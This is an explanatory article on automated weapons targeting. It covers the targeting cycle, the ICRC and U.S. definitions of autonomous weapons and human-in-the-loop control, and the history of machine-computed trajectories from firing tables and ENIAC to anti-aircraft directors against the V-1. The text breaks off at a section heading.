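# Automated weapons targeting: from computed trajectories to machine decisions about whom to strike

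## What does it mean to hand targeting over to a machine?

Automated weapons targeting is the use of machines to do some or all of the finding, choosing and striking of targets in war. Armies first automated the arithmetic of aiming, which mechanical and later electronic computers could do faster than a gunner with a printed table. Machines then took over tracking aircraft and missiles that moved too fast for a crew to follow. Software now helps military staffs choose what to attack, and some weapons strike objects that no person has singled out.

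The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, based on the commander's objectives and the force's capabilities. Firing comes late in that process. A machine can take over one part while people keep the rest, so the claim that "a machine does the targeting" is unclear unless it specifies which part.

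### The steps of the targeting cycle

Militaries divide the work in slightly different ways. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, has six phases: the commander sets objectives, staff develop and check possible targets, analysts match weapons or other means to them, the commander approves a list, units plan and carry out the attacks, and staff assess the results. That cycle suits targets known well in advance. Crews use a quicker sequence for targets that turn up too late for the plan. Italy's reservation to an earlier edition of the doctrine (NATO, 2016) lists the steps of this sequence as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, and puts positive identification of the target in the "fix" step. Both versions involve six jobs: finding, identifying, choosing, computing the aim, guiding the weapon and assessing the result.

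Finding means noticing that something is there. Radars and cameras have long helped with this, and software can search more imagery than any staff could watch and flag objects that might deserve a closer look. Even this modest help affects the later steps, because a human analyst may never see an object the software doesn't flag.

To identify an object, or establish what it is, a machine compares sensor readings with stored patterns, such as the outline of a tank or the pulse of a particular radar. How useful the comparison is depends on what one needs to know. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which the senses or a sensor can detect, from its functional ones, which describe what the target does for the enemy. Analysts usually cannot observe function directly and may have to speculate about it. For example, a camera image can distinguish a lorry from a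 bus but may not show whether the lorry is carrying shells or flour.

Choosing a target means deciding which object to strike, if any, and correctly identifying an object doesn't settle that. According to the Air Force, an object matters as a target only to the extent that it enables enemy actions that hinder the commander's objectives. The same object can therefore gain or lose importance within hours. In one example from the Air Force publication, a ground commander wants a bridge destroyed at a set time to trap enemy troops. If the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to cross, the commander may want to change the bridge's status.

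NATO divides the choice of targets among many people over several stages. A validation board checks proposed targets against the commander's guidance and the law of armed conflict. Some objects go on a no-strike list, sometimes for policy rather than legal reasons. Analysts estimate the harm an attack would do to its surroundings, and the commander then gives final approval to a ranked list. In a planned attack, most of these decisions have been made before a pilot or operator sees the target. Software that drafts the list may therefore influence who is attacked more than any software inside the weapon.

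Computing the aim is the part of targeting that machines have done longest. If a shell takes five seconds to reach an aircraft crossing at 100 metres a second, the gun must point at least 500 metres ahead of the aircraft's current position, with further corrections for gravity, wind and air density. A guided missile keeps correcting its course after launch, using a seeker in its nose to measure where the target is and steering towards it. This already involves a little identification, because the seeker has to keep distinguishing the target from the background and decoys.

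The last job is assessment, which for NATO covers the physical damage, whether the target still functions, and the effect on the larger system it belonged to, along with a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Software can compare images from before and after the attack, but judging whether the target still functions takes the same kind of inference as identifying it did. Staff also use the assessment to recommend further attacks, so an error here carries over into the choice of targets. If one system both proposed the target and assessed the strike, people would need independent evidence to find out that it had gone wrong.

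### Calculation, classification and decision

Across these six jobs, a machine can take on three kinds of task. These are calculation (working out where the projectile will go), classification (working out what an object is) and decision (settling whether to attack it). Public debate tends to conflate the three, often by using the word "precision". If a bomb lands within a metre of its aim point, the calculation was good, but the aim point may still have been the wrong house.

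Mistakes in calculating a trajectory are fairly easy to discover. Engineers can fire the gun on a range, measure where the shell lands, and repeat the test thousands of times. The physics is the same in battle, although the weather and the target's movements are not. Classifying an object as a missile launcher is also either right or wrong, but mistakes are harder to discover because the enemy uses camouflage and decoys, and a strike may leave too little evidence to settle what the object was. Testing a classifier on labelled pictures measures its performance on those pictures, which may not resemble the next war.

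The decision to attack is harder to score, because two competent officers with the same complete information can disagree about whether an attack is worth the expected harm to civilians, and no later measurement will show which of them was right. Evaluators can check whether a machine agrees with a panel of officers, but that check is only as good as the panel's judgment.

Classification and decision are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that weapons which select their own targets use a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature, and speed of a type of military vehicle. When sensor readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. It need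 not judge whether a particular attack is a good idea, because people have already decided that for a whole class of objects. The weapon applies their decision by classifying what its sensors detect.

A strike by an autonomous weapon can be described either as a human decision that a machine carries out or as an attack that nobody decided on. The second description rests on the fact that the user, in the words of the ICRC's position on these weapons, "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about which description fits, and better sensors would not settle it.

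### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept or reject. The ICRC treats such tools as aids to human decisions and excludes them from its analysis of autonomous weapons. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out that the working description in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons would also exclude them. Both exclusions make sense if a person actually makes the decision, but evidence is needed to establish whether people do.

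The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", where "engage" means to apply force. The U.S. Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

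Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, flight or the absence of a crew. Diplomats have argued over the wording for more than a decade. A News reported that at a conference in November 2026, they gave their expert group two more years.

People also describe human control in terms of a decision loop. A person *in* the loop approves each attack. A person *on* the loop supervises and can stop an attack. When people are *out* of the loop, nobody approves or supervises attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon that a person supervises and can stop is therefore still an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and it is also one under the ICRC's.

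The loop terms are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India (2026) cautions. American policy has not been based on them either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The U.S. Department of Defense asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

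Usage of "human in the loop" varies even within one military. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), written by Bloomberg journalists, quotes a revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 in which the phrase means someone who *initiates* actions. Someone who only approves what software has proposed would be in the loop under the common definition but arguably not under this one. The difference matters because approving a suggestion is a different mental act from thinking of it oneself.

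### Four weapons against the definitions

The table sets four kinds of weapon against these definitions.

| Weapon | Who or what classifies the object? | Who or what selects the target? | ICRC definition | U.S. Department of Defense directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | A pressure plate or other sensor | The sensor, when something sets it off | Autonomous | Outside the directive |
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator, perhaps with software | The operator | Not autonomous | Not autonomous while the operator selects every target |
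| Homing missile that a person aims | The person, then the seeker | The person | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches an assigned area | Onboard software | Onboard software | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless an operator has selected a specific target group |

Even a landmine can count as an autonomous weapon. A soldier buries it and leaves, and weight on the plate sets it off. In the ICRC's terms, the sensor measures weight and the target profile is "heavy enough". The mine cannot usefully distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines for this reason. The American directive excludes mines altogether, so the table shows a disagreement about which weapons to include rather than about how a mine works.

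A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, although it has no one aboard and looks like the robot weapon of popular imagination. A person watches the video, picks the target and fires. Software may keep the aircraft level or draw boxes around vehicles on the screen, but that doesn't make the drone autonomous as long as a person selects and engages the target.

Whether firing a homing missile hands targeting over to a machine depends on how people use it. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that somebody has already defined. Some missiles, though, switch on their seekers only after launch and home on what they find. The U.S. Department of Defense still classes these as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fires the same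 missile into a crowded strait, it may home on a ship that nobody picked.

Just Security notes that some drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone but are semi-autonomous in practice, because their users require an operator to approve each strike. That requirement may be a rule or a software setting. An outsider who examined the aircraft might not be able to tell whether it was semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, and an army under pressure could make it fully autonomous without buying a new weapon.

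Even with the fourth weapon, the drone that picks its own target in an assigned area, it can be unclear whether a person or the machine chose the target, because the answer depends on how large a "target" is. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected a specific object there, probably propane tanks. The finding rests on Ukrainian officials, specialists and an examination of the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, the facts fit two readings: the operators chose the target, a petrol station, and the machine chose a point on it, or the operators chose only a place and the machine chose the target. The definitions do not specify how precisely a person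 must choose.

A delay between selection and attack causes the same problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected the formation, but the swarm would have to search for individual tanks thought to belong to it. The American directive does not settle whether the commander's choice still covers those tanks. It seems more natural to say that it does not, since the software would have to work out afresh which tanks the commander meant.

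### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

A weapon can be autonomous without AI, as the mine and more elaborate machines show. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The ICRC lists close-in defence guns, which shoot down incoming missiles, among existing weapons with autonomous modes.

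Most autonomous weapons in use today attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent and a human supervisor can step in. The ICRC points out that such objects are military by their nature. This makes them among the easiest targets to classify. An object approaching a warship at twice the speed of sound, for example, is unlikely to be civilian. A good record in that setting is therefore evidence only of how well the weapons handle easy cases. An apartment block that fighters are using as a headquarters is harder to identify, because it looks much like the one next door and recognizing it takes knowledge of what goes on inside.

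AI without autonomy is just as common. A program that sorts intelligence reports and suggests targets may use the most advanced machine learning and never control a weapon. Ukraine's defence ministry, as Outlook India reports, describes interceptor drones that use AI to fly the last stretch to an incoming drone after an operator has selected it and given the order to engage. A ban on AI in weapons would therefore not cover landmines, which work without it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow a system that proposes targets faster than anyone can read the reasons for them.

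### Does reliability carry over?

Those who favour giving machines a larger part in targeting can point to a real record. Computers do the arithmetic of aiming faster than people, don't tire, and give the same answer to the same problem every time. Some of these advantages plainly extend further along the targeting cycle. For example, boredom and fatigue don't affect a classifier.

But a consistent classifier with a flaw will repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions recur. Gunners trust a fire-control computer because it has been tested in firing trials, the physics is known, and errors show up in where the shell lands. There is some similar evidence for trusting a machine's classifications, though how much depends on the target and on the enemy's efforts to deceive. It is unclear what a trial of a machine's decisions to attack would measure. Does proven reliability in calculation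 give any reason to trust a machine to classify targets, or to decide to attack them?

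## Why were trajectory calculations given to machines?

Armies gave trajectory calculations to machines because they needed far more than people could finish in time. The work was also unusually easy to hand over because mathematicians had already reduced it to steps that took little judgment, and people could check the answers in several ways.

### Why a shell's path has no simple formula

A projectile's path is easy to calculate without air resistance. Gravity accelerates it downward at g = 9.81 metres per second squared and nothing slows its forward motion, so the path is a parabola. Over level ground, a projectile launched at speed v and angle θ travels v² sin(2θ)/g. At 100 m/s and 45 degrees, it would land 1,019 m away.

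Air resistance spoils this. Drag depends on the ball's speed, and the speed depends on how much drag has already slowed the ball. Drag also acts against the direction of travel, which keeps changing, so nobody can work out the horizontal and vertical motions separately. Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, gives the equations that American ballisticians used from the First World War onwards:

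d²x/dt² = −F · dx/dt

d²y/dt² = −F · dy/dt − g

Here x is the distance along the ground, y is the height, and F = G(v) · H(y) / C. G(v) is the air's resistance to a standard projectile at speed v, H(y) allows for thinner air higher up, and C adjusts the result to the particular shell.

The drag function G came from experiments. Experimenters fired shells at proving grounds, measured how quickly they slowed down, and put the results in a table. Air resistance rises gently at low speeds, steeply around the speed of sound, and then gently again. Even if drag grew with the square of the speed, no formula in ordinary functions would give the landing point. With a measured table in the equations, ballisticians had to calculate the path piece by piece.

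### One step of a trajectory

If drag slows the same ball by 0.001 times the square of its speed, the drag deceleration at the launch speed of 100 m/s is 10 m/s². Because the ball is rising at 45 degrees, this deceleration has components of 7.07 m/s² each against the forward motion and the climb.

The calculation treats these decelerations as constant for one second. The horizontal speed falls from 70.7 to 63.6 m/s. The vertical speed loses 7.1 m/s to drag and 9.8 m/s to gravity, so it falls from 70.7 to 53.8 m/s. The simplest rule for the ball's position uses the speeds at the start of the second, which puts the ball 71 m along and 71 m up. Its overall speed is now 83.4 m/s, which gives a new drag deceleration of 6.9 m/s², and the next step starts from these values.

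After thirteen such steps, the ball lands just under 620 m from the start. This is slightly too far, because each step uses the ball's speed at the beginning of the second, and the ball slows during that second. Shorter steps reduce the error, and the answer settles at about 596 m, less than three-fifths of the range in a vacuum.

A better rule, such as Heun's method, can also reduce the error. One calculates a trial step, works out the deceleration at the end of it, then repeats the step with the average of the starting and finishing decelerations. For this ball, Heun's method gives speeds of 64.5 and 55.1 m/s after one second, correct to the last digit shown. It takes roughly twice the arithmetic per step.

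### Firing tables and the people who computed them

A gun crew cannot do these calculations between shots, so armies did them in advance and printed the results. *50 Years of Army Computing* (Bergin, 2000) describes firing tables in which a soldier could look up the barrel elevation needed for a given shell and propellant charge to reach a given range. The tables also listed corrections for wind, air temperature and density, the weight of the shell, its speed on leaving the barrel, and drift (the sideways movement of a spinning shell).

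According to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), each combination of weapon and ammunition needed a separate table. Every new gun or shell therefore meant more work. In the United States, the Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland was responsible for this work. Men had done most of the computing during the First World War. During the Second, the laboratory recruited about 200 women with the job title "computer", according to Light's *When Computers Were Women* (1999). Many of them worked at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, which took on part of the work.

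One of them, Kathleen McNulty, had graduated in mathematics in 1942 but had never heard of numerical integration, the step-by-step method. In the recollections that Light quotes, she had to find a projectile's position for every tenth of a second of its flight, using an equation with about fifteen multiplications and a square root. The projectile wobbled badly as it slowed to the speed of sound, and the computers might then shorten the interval to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines they checked their figures with Simpson's rule, a formula for adding up a changing quantity from a few of its values, so a slip would show up before it spoiled much of the trajectory.

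The army graded this work "subprofessional", although it involved solving nonlinear differential equations. This may be partly because artillery officers had broken it down into simple steps. The astronomer Forrest Moulton introduced numerical integration to American ballistics during the First World War, and in the early 1920s officers turned his mathematics into printed forms and instructions that mostly required addition and looking up values in tables. Bullynck quotes a 1921 manual that instructs the human computer, entry by entry, to copy a value from one sheet, look up its logarithm, add two figures and look up the result in another table. He compares these instructions to an algorithm that a machine could carry out. They were written some 25 years before ENIAC, the army's first electronic computer, performed such calculations.

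Devising the method and deciding where it needed shorter steps took judgment. After that, two people who worked correctly from the same sheet would get the same answer. The measured drag table was separate from the procedure. The Aberdeen ballistician L.S. Dederick explained in 1928 that if the proving ground produced better measurements, the human computer received a new table and carried on as before. This separation also meant that the computer could work through a bad table without noticing.

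### The differential analyser

By 1935 the laboratory at Aberdeen had its first large calculating machine, a differential analyser, which the engineer Vannevar Bush had designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This analogue machine represented quantities such as speed by the continuous motion of its parts instead of by digits. Its connected mechanical integrators continuously did the adding up that a human computer did in steps. An attendant fed in the air resistance by following a plotted drag curve with a pointer.

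Weik (1961) recounts in *The ENIAC Story* that the analyser's mechanical amplifiers, which strengthened the tiny turning forces from the integrators, often failed near the end of a long trajectory, and the operators lost the whole computation. Engineers at the Moore School, which had a larger analyser, replaced the amplifiers with electronic ones and added photoelectric devices to follow the curves. In Weik's account, these changes raised the output of both machines at least tenfold. From 1942 the army had exclusive use of the Moore School's analyser, and crews ran both machines day and night.

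Harry Polachek, in a passage that Bullynck quotes, judged the analyser's solutions less accurate than those people worked out by hand. The army accepted the lower accuracy because it needed the tables. Polachek (1997) recalls in *Before the ENIAC* that the backlog still kept growing despite the university's help.

Weik reports that a 60-second trajectory took a skilled person with a desk calculator about 20 hours and the differential analyser 15 minutes. ENIAC later took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. The figure for hand calculation is the least certain. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts it at 12 hours, and Light gives anything from 20 minutes to several days across the various methods and machines. Bullynck estimates that the analyser was about fifty times faster than a person, not counting preparation, which fits 12 hours better than 20. On any of these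 figures, hand computation was far too slow for an army bringing in new weapons.

According to the historian Abbate (2012), a single firing table took a month of continuous work by either the analyser or a large team of people. At 15 minutes each, a month is enough for nearly 2,900 trajectories. ENIAC could calculate that many in about a day, not counting setup time.

### ENIAC

Eckert and Mauchly, the engineers behind ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer), said the project began because the Moore School had so much ballistic work that everyone there was convinced they needed a faster machine. The army signed a contract for $61,700 in June 1943, and the cost eventually reached $486,804. The finished machine weighed over 30 tons and could perform 5,000 additions a second.

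Many engineers doubted that anything with so many vacuum tubes could work for long. Herman Goldstine, the army officer who oversaw the project, later said in a talk that Bergin reprints that the machine had over 17,000 tubes and ran at 100,000 pulses a second, which meant 1.7 billion opportunities for an error every second. Running for 12 hours without a mistake required a failure rate of at most about one in 100 trillion. The project's engineers tried to achieve this by testing components rigorously and running them below their normal ratings.

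ENIAC took time to become reliable. After the army moved it to Aberdeen in 1947, Weik writes, "Down times were long; error-free running periods were short." Harry Reed, who joined the laboratory in 1950, remembered that once the machine had settled down, it ran for about two weeks without an error. He also remembered spending several weeks preparing a program. The figure of 30 seconds per trajectory excludes that work, though the same preparation could serve many trajectories of the same kind.

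ENIAC's speed also changed the mathematics. People had used fairly complicated methods so that they could take fewer, larger steps. Bullynck explains that ENIAC's designers chose Heun's simpler method and took very small steps. The drag tables were accurate to only four digits, and tiny rounding errors could now build up over so many steps. The mathematician Hans Rademacher studied how fast these errors would accumulate, and his results helped the designers settle on ten digits for each number. I.J. Schoenberg worked on smoothing the rough drag curves.

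The machine could take over one of the choices that McNulty described. The ENIAC team devised a scheme in which the machine would apply different rules for reading the drag table depending on whether the shell's speed was below, near or above the speed of sound. This was a decision only in a limited sense, because people had worked out beforehand what to do in each zone and the machine only had to compare a number with two limits. Bullynck quotes an Aberdeen report of 1949: "the machine does not solve a problem". The person preparing the problem had to devise the method for solving it.

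ENIAC was built for the Second World War but came too late to be used in it. The Moore School dedicated it in February 1946, and the army accepted it that July, almost a year after Japan's surrender. People and differential analysers did most of the wartime calculations, with some help from two IBM relay calculators, which used electromechanical switches. Columbia University says these reached Aberdeen in December 1944. ENIAC's first job was a set of hydrogen-bomb calculations for the Los Alamos laboratory. It later became the main machine for computing the army's and air force's ballistic tables.

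### Guidance computers aboard missiles

Gunners use a firing table to aim before they fire, and an ordinary shell cannot be steered afterward. A ballistic missile accelerates for several minutes while its engines burn, then coasts for most of its flight. Where it lands depends mainly on its position, speed and direction when the engines stop.

The margin for error in a missile's speed at engine cut-off is extremely small. To fly 10,000 km on the path that takes the least energy, a missile needs a speed of about 7,200 m/s. Ignoring the air and the Earth's rotation, an extra 1 m/s carries the warhead about 6 km too far. An engine accelerating the missile at 50 m/s² adds that much speed in a fiftieth of a second. A person who pressed the cut-off switch a fifth of a second late would send the warhead some 60 km past the target.

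Engineers steered some early missiles by radio from the ground, but an enemy might jam the radio link. Inertial guidance avoids this by putting the instruments and the computer on board. Gyroscopes track the missile's orientation, and accelerometers measure the push of the engines. The computer adds up the accelerations over very short intervals to find the speed, then adds up the speeds to find the position. It compares the results with the planned course, adjusts the steering and shuts down the engines at the right moment. McNulty did much the same step-by-step addition on paper, but the onboard computer works from fresh measurements and has to finish each step in time to use the answer, which no human crew could have done.

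Inertial guidance still depends on information from outside the missile. An accelerometer cannot register gravity, because gravity pulls equally on the instrument and the missile around it. So programmers have to supply a model of the Earth's gravitational field, and any mistake in the model causes an error in the computed position. They also have to supply the exact locations of the launch site and the target.

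In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined how anyone could know how accurate the missiles were. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half the warheads should land. Since no country has fired intercontinental missiles in a nuclear war, the published figures depend on tests. American crews fired test missiles from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but in a war with the Soviet Union the missiles would have flown north across the Arctic, without the preparation that precedes a test.

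Sceptics argued that unfamiliar conditions along the northern route might push every warhead off in the same direction. Defenders of the official figures replied that engineers understood the separate sources of error and could calculate their effects on a route nobody had flown. MacKenzie argued that test results alone could not settle the dispute, because people first had to agree that a test flight was enough like a wartime one. He also argued that people who worked closely on guidance were often more aware of the uncertainties than officials who relied on their figures.

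The missiles might still have hit their targets. The same laws of gravity apply over the Arctic and the Pacific, and repeatedly hitting a small area thousands of kilometres away is good evidence that the instruments and the computer work. But repeated shots along one route mainly show how widely missiles scatter on that route. They are weaker evidence about an error that every missile would share on another route. Artillery crews have an easier time because an observer can often see where the first shells land and tell them how to correct the next ones.

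### Checking the answer and checking the inputs

The case for delegating trajectory calculations to machines is strong because the physics is known and people can find the machine's errors, often before anyone fires a gun. They can repeat a calculation by hand or on a different machine, at least while somebody still has the skill. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Feeling of Power", that skill has died out. ENIAC's operators could also see a calculation go wrong as it ran. Reed recalled following the projectile's progress in the machine's lights and seeing whether it had gone below ground or off into space.

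People can also measure the errors, and Bullynck recounts that Bell Labs built a relay computer to do this in 1944. It took in data from test firings with a gun director, a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and computed how far they differed from the trajectory and fuse time in the ballistic tables. Mathematicians can estimate some errors before anybody fires a shot, as Rademacher did with rounding errors.

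These checks are much better at finding bad arithmetic than bad inputs. Before 1943, Aberdeen calculated a new shell's trajectory using the existing drag curve for whichever type of shell looked most similar. A human computer could make no arithmetic errors, pass every Simpson's-rule check, and still produce a table for a slightly different shell. More computing power alone would not have solved this problem. Better electronic timing equipment later let the laboratory measure each new projectile's drag directly.

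If the true drag on the ball in the worked example is 10 percent higher than the figure in the calculation, the ball will land at about 574 m instead of 596, or 22 m short. The crude one-second steps produced an error of almost the same size in the other direction. A faster computer could remove that error by taking shorter steps, but it would not correct the error from the wrong drag figure.

A firing trial would reveal this mistake but might miss others that arise only in the field. A worn barrel may launch the shell more slowly than the table assumes, or the wind higher up may differ from the wind at the gun. Time is an input too, and a small timing error in the Patriot air-defence system contributed to a deadly failure in 1991. The calculation also needs the target's position, which surveyors can measure in advance for a bridge but which has to be predicted for a moving aircraft.

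## Can a machine hit a fast-moving target better than a crew?

A machine can aim better than people at a fast target on a steady course, mainly because it finishes the calculation while the answer is still useful. The advantage shrinks when the target turns. Hits also depend on the quality of the gun, shell and radar, so it is hard to say how much the computer contributes to any success.

### Aiming at where the aircraft will be

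Gunners must aim ahead of a moving aircraft, by 2 km if it flies at 100 m/s and the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive. But the flight time depends on how far away the aim point is. A predictor, which Americans called a director, is a computer that solves this problem by guessing the flight time and then correcting the guess.

Suppose an aircraft is 7,750 m from the gun, flying at 100 m/s at right angles to the line of sight, and the shell averages 400 m/s. A shell would take 19.4 seconds to reach the aircraft's present position, and in that time the aircraft moves 1,938 m. That point is 7,988 m from the gun, so the shell needs 19.97 seconds to reach it, by which time the aircraft will have moved 1,997 m. Repeating the calculation gives 20.01 seconds and 2,001 m, and further repetitions hardly change the answer.

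The first answer was 63 m short. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, reports that a shell had to burst within about ten metres of an aircraft to be of any use. A shot aimed with the first answer would therefore have missed, but the second answer would have been good enough. The method settles quickly because the shell is four times as fast as the aircraft. An error of one second in the flight time moves the aim point by 100 m, which changes the next flight time by a quarter of a second at most.

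If shells flew at a constant speed, designers could have solved the equation directly. But shells slow down, so designers built the firing tables into the machine. The American company Sperry did this with shaped metal cams. Bell Telephone Laboratories used shaped electrical resistors in its M-9 director, which represented distances and speeds as voltages. The M-9 worked out the target's speed from its changing position, multiplied the speed by the flight time, and added the result to the present position. It continuously fed the new flight time back into the calculation.

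In tests around December 1941, the electronic prototype did about as well as Sperry's mechanical directors, or perhaps slightly worse. The army had already ordered 200 of the electronic model because it needed directors urgently and the firms that could machine precision parts were overstretched.

### Wiener's statistical predictor

A director has to infer the aircraft's speed from imperfect position readings. If two readings a second apart are each 5 m out, in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 10 m/s. If the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, that puts the aim point 200 m off. Using readings ten seconds apart cuts the error to 20 m, but if the aircraft started turning during those ten seconds, the director is working from an old course.

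Turns are the harder problem. The standard directors, including the M-9, assumed that the aircraft would fly straight and level. A gentle turn, with a sideways acceleration of 0.1 g, carries an aircraft flying at 100 m/s nearly 200 m off its straight path in 20 seconds. Faster arithmetic doesn't help, because the pilot may not yet have decided to turn when the gun fires.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener hoped that statistics would let a machine hit aircraft better than a crew could. An aircraft cannot change direction instantly, and pilots may have habits, so past movements may help predict later ones. From December 1940, Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a device to predict an aircraft's path, and the engineer Julian Bigelow joined him. Mindell recounts that their first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently at a corner. Their second used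 the correlation between an aircraft's past and later movements.

For a simplified example, suppose that an aircraft's sideways deviation from its average line has a correlation of 0.6 with its deviation 20 seconds later, and that the typical deviation stays the same. If the aircraft is now 50 m to the left, the best linear guess is that it will be 0.6 × 50 = 30 m to the left when the shell arrives. Wiener's method used the whole recorded track instead of one reading. It gave each past moment a weight, and chose the weights that minimised the average squared error:

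E[(x(t + T) − x̂(t + T))²]

Here x is the aircraft's true position, x̂ is the predicted one, T is how far ahead the machine must predict, and E is the average over many cases. The method also reduced the effect of tracking jitter, because jitter carries little information about where the aircraft will go.

George Stibitz of Bell Labs, who supervised the project for the government's research committee, tried the machine in July 1942 and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". But the theory assumed a very long record of the target's past motion, and a gun crew might track it for only a few seconds.

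Wiener's predictor also minimised the wrong quantity, the mean squared error. Squaring makes large misses count much more than small ones, yet a shell that misses by 50 m is as useless as one that misses by 500 m. By Wiener's measure, a predictor that always misses by 20 m is better than one that scores a direct hit half the time and misses by 100 m the other half, even though only the second would bring anything down.

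Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, observe that the design's success also depended partly on the type of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit. Statistics from past flights become less useful once pilots learn how the guns aim and change their habits. Bomber crews did learn to avoid flying straight and level.

On recorded flights, Wiener's method did only marginally better than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs, and the committee ended the project in January 1943. Wiener objected that the comparison used only two courses. His complaint was fair, but it gave the committee no reason to build his more complicated machine. Engineers used his mathematics in filtering and control long after the war.

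### The guns against the V-1

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb. Its autopilot held it on a steady course and it took no evasive action, which made it an almost perfect target for the existing directors. It was still hard to shoot down because it flew at about 170 m/s, usually below 1,000 m, and sometimes survived several hits.

Gunners fought the V-1 with new equipment that automated most of the work. The SCR-584 radar could follow a target by itself, using a beam that pointed slightly off-centre and rotated 30 times a second. If the V-1 drifted to one side, the echo grew stronger each time the beam swung that way, and motors turned the antenna until the echo stayed equally strong throughout the rotation. The M-9 converted the radar's readings into aiming instructions, and power drives moved the gun.

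The proximity fuze, a miniature radar in the shell, detonated the shell when it came near the target. Older fuzes burst at a time chosen before firing. For a shell moving at 400 m/s, an error of a tenth of a second puts the burst 40 m from the intended point. People still selected the target, and they had to track it optically when the tracking radar could not separate it from ground echoes or nearby aircraft.

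At first the guns destroyed less than 10 percent of the V-1s they engaged, according to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, a study based on British archives. On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, ordered almost 1,000 guns to move from the Kent Downs to the coast. Over the following weeks their success rate rose to 17 percent and eventually to 74 percent.

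Those weekly percentages match figures that the minister Duncan Sandys gave the press in September 1944. Alexander describes them in one place as shares of the V-1s the guns engaged and in another as shares of those observed, which may be a larger number. The totals for the two periods are clearer:

| | 12 June to 15 July | 15 July to 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| V-1s observed by the defences | 2,934 | 3,791 |
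| Destroyed by guns | 261 (9%) | 1,198 (32%) |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924 (31%) | 847 (22%) |
| Destroyed by balloons | 55 (2%) | 176 (5%) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (43%) | 1,070 (28%) |

The guns' share more than tripled while the fighters' share fell, probably in part because the guns now destroyed some V-1s that fighters would otherwise have caught. All the defences together destroyed 42 percent of observed V-1s before the move and 59 percent after it, a large improvement but much smaller than the one in the gunners' figures.

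The guns' improvement cannot be credited entirely to the computer, because too much else changed at the same time. Trees and buildings had blocked the view from many of the inland sites, but on the coast the gunners could see the V-1s coming and no longer had to hold their fire for fighters in pursuit. Faster powered guns replaced hand-operated ones, and more of the new radars arrived. Crews could use proximity fuzes freely because the shells fell into the sea. Engineers who had developed the radar also went from battery to battery, adjusting equipment and training crews.

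A British analysis estimated that the proximity fuze alone was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the older fuze. With the older fuzes and radars, the powered 3.7-inch guns had needed 600 rounds for each V-1 they destroyed. By August they needed 100 to 150, a four- to sixfold improvement. If the estimate is roughly right, the fuze could account for all of the improvement. Mindell also credits "automated guns" with both the early 10 percent and the later 34 percent of the attack, so on his account some of the automatic equipment was already in place when the guns were doing badly.

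The campaign is good evidence that radar, computer, powered gun and proximity fuze worked well together against a target that flew straight. But it does not show whether the machine did better than a crew would have with the same guns, fuzes and field of fire.

Ivan Getting, who had led work on the radar, argued in 1945 that people guessed wrongly, reacted slowly, succumbed to "battle fever" and could not use all the data that radar gave them. He was seeking priority for his own automatic naval system at the time. A team of army officers and Bell Labs staff who toured the batteries in 1944 reported that operators had to juggle too many sources of data about the target's position. Mindell attributes much of this trouble to the way separate organisations designed the radar and the director, rather than to the limits of human performance.

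### Thirty seconds to react

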